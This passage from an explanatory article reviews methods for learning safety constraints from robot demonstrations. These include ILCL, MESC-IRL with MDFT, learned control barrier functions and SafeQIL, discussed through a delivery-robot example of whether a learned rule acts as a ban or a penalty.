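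ILCL can't handle that slip either, because it gives a formula a score of zero if even one expert trajectory breaks it. One mistaken run through the staff room would give the true rule a zero, while a formula with an invented exception for that run could score well. The deduction for length discourages such formulas, but it can't raise the true rule's score. If the driver happened to pass a fire extinguisher first, the learner could conclude that the room is off limits until the robot has passed that extinguisher. But the formula is readable, so someone who works in the building could see that nobody ever made such a rule.

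## What a learned rule does in a new situation

Once the delivery robot drives itself, it acts on whatever rule it has learned. Whether that rule is a ban or a penalty starts to matter when the robot would gain more by breaking it, which can happen even if its parcels are no more valuable than before.

### Two mistakes and when each is worse

Suppose a flood closes the detour. The best remaining route that keeps the rule goes through the basement and has a reward of −20, so the gain from using the room rises from 2 to 16. A hundred detours with ordinary parcels showed only that the penalty was at least 5.5. The table compares a robot that treats the rule as a ban with one that assumes the penalty is 5.5, if both always choose the route with the highest reward. In the last row, the robot carries an antidote, and a bonus for early arrival raises the gain to 40.

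| Situation | Gain from violation | Robot with a ban | Robot with a penalty of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcel | 2 | Detour | Detour |
| Detour flooded | 16 | Basement | Room |
| Detour flooded, basement locked | Depends on the cost of not delivering | Stops | Room, if that cost is high enough |
| Antidote on board | 40 | Detour | Room |

If the true rule is a penalty of 5.5, the robot that learned a ban loses 10.5 on each run during the flood and 34.5 on the antidote run. If the true rule is a ban, the robot that learned a penalty breaks it in all three unusual situations, and will do so whenever they recur, because entering scores higher than staying out even after the learned penalty is subtracted.

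When the gain from entering is small, a designer who is unsure whether a rule is absolute should risk an unnecessary ban rather than a wrongful entry. People notice a late or stuck robot and can let it through, but nobody can undo its entry into a room full of sterile equipment. However, the loss from an unnecessary ban grows one for one with the gain, while the harm from a wrongful entry is the same whatever the robot carries. The harm from a delay may also be as hard to undo as contamination, for example when the robot is carrying an antidote.

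A learner that keeps probabilities over possible penalties can weigh the two mistakes. If it gives a 90% probability to a penalty of 5.5 and a 10% probability to a penalty of 1,000, which is close to a ban, the expected penalty is about 105, so the robot stays out even with the antidote. A literal ban is harder to handle, because any nonzero probability of an infinite penalty makes the expected penalty infinite. Nobody has demonstrated the basement route, so the learner can't completely rule out a ban there either. When the detour floods, it would have to refuse both routes and stop.

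### Rules carried to other bodies and grids

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a rule learned from one robot works for others. The rule came from their simulated Ant robot, which had to stay in front of a line at x = −3. They applied this rule to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot called Point. Point earned reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle with a radius of 10, about 40% of which lies behind the line. Point has no legs, so for this test they trained the constraint network only on the Ant's position, an input that both robots have.

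On average over five training runs, agents that used the learned rule matched an expert's reward. Two competing methods also kept their agents from breaking the rule, but those agents earned less than one trained without any rule, even though that agent's episodes ended as soon as it broke the rule. The competing methods must have banned much more than the true rule did. One of them, a form of imitation learning, had done as well as Anwar and colleagues' method on the original tasks, so matching the demonstrators on the original task is weak evidence that a learner has found the right rule.

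Moving the rule to a new task changed how much an agent could gain by breaking it, but the design couldn't show whether the rule was absolute or tradeable. Episodes ended at the line, so an agent had nothing to gain beyond it. The weight on violations also rose during training for as long as an agent kept breaking the learned rule, so a more valuable shortcut would only have led to a larger weight.

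A learned rule can also depend on the body of the robot that demonstrated it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* cites a proof by Qadri and others that, under certain conditions, an ideal learner marks both the forbidden places and every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid them. If a light robot can stop instantly at the staff room's door, only the room is off limits. A loaded trolley that needs two metres to stop must also avoid heading for the door at full speed from a metre away. A rule learned from the light robot would be too loose for the trolley.

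Glazier and colleagues tested transfer on 50 random grids with unreliable moves. MESC-IRL first learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on a base grid. The researchers then moved the start, the goal, the coloured tiles and the constrained tiles, and supplied 50 new demonstrations on the new grid. MESC-IRL learned the new grid's rules twice, once from scratch and once starting from the penalties it already had. Starting from the earlier penalties led to a higher average reward, behaviour closer to the demonstrators' and faster learning.

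The constrained tiles had moved, so the head start probably helped through its penalties on colours and directions of movement. Some of the improvement may come from extra data, since the learner with the head start had seen 100 demonstrations and the other only 50. Both had seen demonstrations on the new grid, whereas a robot in a newly flooded building has none.

Every penalty in this test was again 50, far more than the demonstrators lost by going around a tile. Raising the reward for reaching the goal wouldn't make crossing worthwhile, because an agent collects that reward on either route. But if each step lowered the reward by more than about 60 instead of 4, demonstrators who faced a penalty of 50 would cross the tile, while those who obeyed a ban would still go around it. Neither Glazier and colleagues nor Anwar and colleagues raised the gain from crossing far enough to test whether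 a transferred rule would predict crossing or going around.

### Copying how people weigh a rule

Glazier and colleagues (2021) add a second stage after learning the penalties. The system combines two policies, one that pursues the goal and ignores the rules, and one that maximises the reward minus the learned penalties. It does this with multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model in which people reach a decision by shifting their attention between considerations.

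For the delivery robot, the considerations are the goal and the rules. Each route's score on a consideration is the probability that the matching policy would choose it. With an ordinary parcel and a learned penalty of 4.9, the goal policy gives the room 0.88 and the detour 0.12, while the rule policy gives them 0.05 and 0.95. At each moment the model attends to one consideration, picked at random with fixed probabilities, and calculates each route's advantage over the average of the others. The room's advantage is 0.76 when attention is on the goal and −0.90 when it is on the rules. The model adds these advantages to a running total:

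new total = S × old total + current advantage

The matrix S makes old advantages fade and lets similar options suppress each other. After a set number of steps, or once a total passes a threshold, the robot takes the option with the highest total.

If the robot gives equal attention to both considerations, the two advantages nearly cancel, and it would use the room on a large share of runs. A penalty of 4.9 corresponds to staff who use the room on 5% of runs. The robot would use it more often because the rule policy already weighs the reward against the penalty, and the goal policy counts the reward again.

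Glazier and colleagues proved that MDFT can reproduce some choices that a weighted average of the two policies can't. Suppose the goal policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the middle action exactly 1/3, so that action can never be the single most likely choice. People often favour such a compromise, and MDFT can reproduce that preference.

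They then ran both methods on 100 random grids. For each grid, MESC-IRL learned the penalties from 200 demonstrations by a policy that was optimal under the true penalties. The researchers generated 200 trajectories per method at each setting of the weights. MDFT took shorter paths than the weighted average, incurred lower penalties and violated fewer constraints. Its behaviour was also closer to the demonstrations, especially when the weights favoured the rules.

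This is good evidence that MDFT combines the two policies better than averaging does. It isn't evidence that the result is human-like, because the demonstrators were simulated. They were also optimal, so they showed none of the biases that MDFT was designed to describe. Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people to future work.

Copying people and obeying a rule are also different goals. A system that warns drivers needs to predict when they will speed, even for bad reasons, so it is more useful if its model reproduces their mistakes. A robot that acted on such a model would make those mistakes itself. Suppose the robot can go through the middle of the staff room, across one corner, or around it. A model that favours compromises may send it across the corner, which still breaks the rule if the rule is a ban.

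People's exceptions can still show what a stated rule leaves out. If staff take every antidote through the room, a robot that refuses to do so has misunderstood the rule. The designer would want the robot to copy that exception but not a mistake, and a model that explains all choices as preferences can't distinguish the two.

### A filter learned from demonstrations

The safety filter in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, uses a control barrier function, B, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the ordinary controller's own that satisfies

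rate of change of B + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when B does. Suppose B is the distance in metres to the staff room's door, and α(B) is the same number in metres per second. Two metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit is 0.5, and at the door it is zero. The reward doesn't appear in this condition, so the filter keeps the robot out just as firmly with an antidote on board as with stationery.

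To learn B, the method trains one network to give high values to states that the filtered controller visits and low values to states that the expert visits. States with values above a threshold count as forbidden. The method uses these labels on simulated runs to train a second network, B. The table compares the resulting filter with one trained on true labels.

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Reached the goal, learned labels | Reached the goal, true labels |
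|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

A filter of this kind enforces a ban exactly only if B is right, and a learned B is only approximately right. The quadrotor hit the ground in about one run in six. Removing a shortcut that speeds up training reduced collisions to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels. The simple robot never collided, but it failed to reach its goal in about a fifth of runs. The filter with true labels also failed in 14% of runs, so most of these failures weren't due to errors in the learned rule.

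The first network also marked areas far from the demonstrations as forbidden. In the flooded building, such a filter would probably block the basement along with the staff room. Results depend heavily on the threshold, which the paper suggests choosing by trying values between 0 and 1 on validation data. But counting collisions in that data requires knowing where the forbidden region is, and in a real application the designer is still trying to find that out.

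### Scoring states nobody visited

SafeQIL, the 2026 algorithm from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trains a policy directly, without producing a separate rule. It penalises unfamiliar states and also caps their value. For each one, it looks up a similar state in the demonstrations and estimates the long-run reward of what the demonstrator did there. If an action in the unfamiliar state has a higher estimated value, training lowers that estimate. (The printed formula selects the least similar demonstrated state, although the text calls it the closest.) For the delivery robot, the cap would remove most of the apparent advantage of turning towards the room.

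The tests used four simulated tasks from a set called Safety-Gymnasium. For each task, a person controlled the robot by keyboard and recorded 40 demonstrations without violations. The table gives averages over three training runs. Cost measures violations, and "no rule" is an agent trained only for reward.

| Task | Cost, no rule | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, no rule | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, person |
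|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with ignoring the rule, though the button result varied widely between runs. On three of the tasks, the person earned more reward than SafeQIL and never broke the rule. SafeQIL therefore made both kinds of mistake on those tasks, entering forbidden states and giving up reward that the rule allowed.

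The ceiling seems to contribute less than the penalty for unfamiliar states. On the first task, removing the ceiling lowered the average cost to 29.0, although the results varied more between runs. Removing the penalty raised the cost to 45.0. Recording two, four or eight times as many demonstrations generally made SafeQIL and its competitors worse. The paper suggests that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions.

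In the flooded building, SafeQIL would also treat the basement and the staff room as equally unfamiliar, although the detours suggest a rule only about the staff room.

### When no permitted action is left

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, compare ways of enforcing a rule. Barrier filters enforce it at every moment as long as a permitted action exists. Methods that train a policy to meet a budget control only the expected cost, and penalties added to the reward provide only soft safety. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, filters had violation rates at or near zero once deployed, compared with 1% to 10% for reward penalties. They offer these figures only as guidance because the studies used different tasks and measures.

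Filters need a model of how the system moves, restrict exploration the most, and become harder to use as the number of variables grows. On this comparison, a filter suits a rule that must hold at every moment on a well-understood machine. A penalty is easier to apply to a complicated machine, but the designer has to accept some violations.

A filter can also run out of permitted actions if it has to satisfy two conditions at once. Some filters also require the system to keep getting closer to a target state. When a cart balances a pole near the end of its track, keeping the cart on the track may require letting the pole tilt for a moment. Designers handle this with a slack variable, which lets the system miss the target condition by some amount, with a penalty, while the barrier condition stays strict.

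The delivery robot's designer could put the slack on the room's rule instead, so that the robot may enter only if it has no other way to deliver. During the flood, it would use the basement, and go through the room only if the basement were locked too. Kushwaha and Biron warn that slack weakens a filter's guarantee. The designer would also have to specify that stopping doesn't count as a solution, because a robot that can stand still always has a permitted action. The robot would still take the detour with the antidote, however urgent the delivery, because this slack depends on whether another route exists, not on how much time the room would save.
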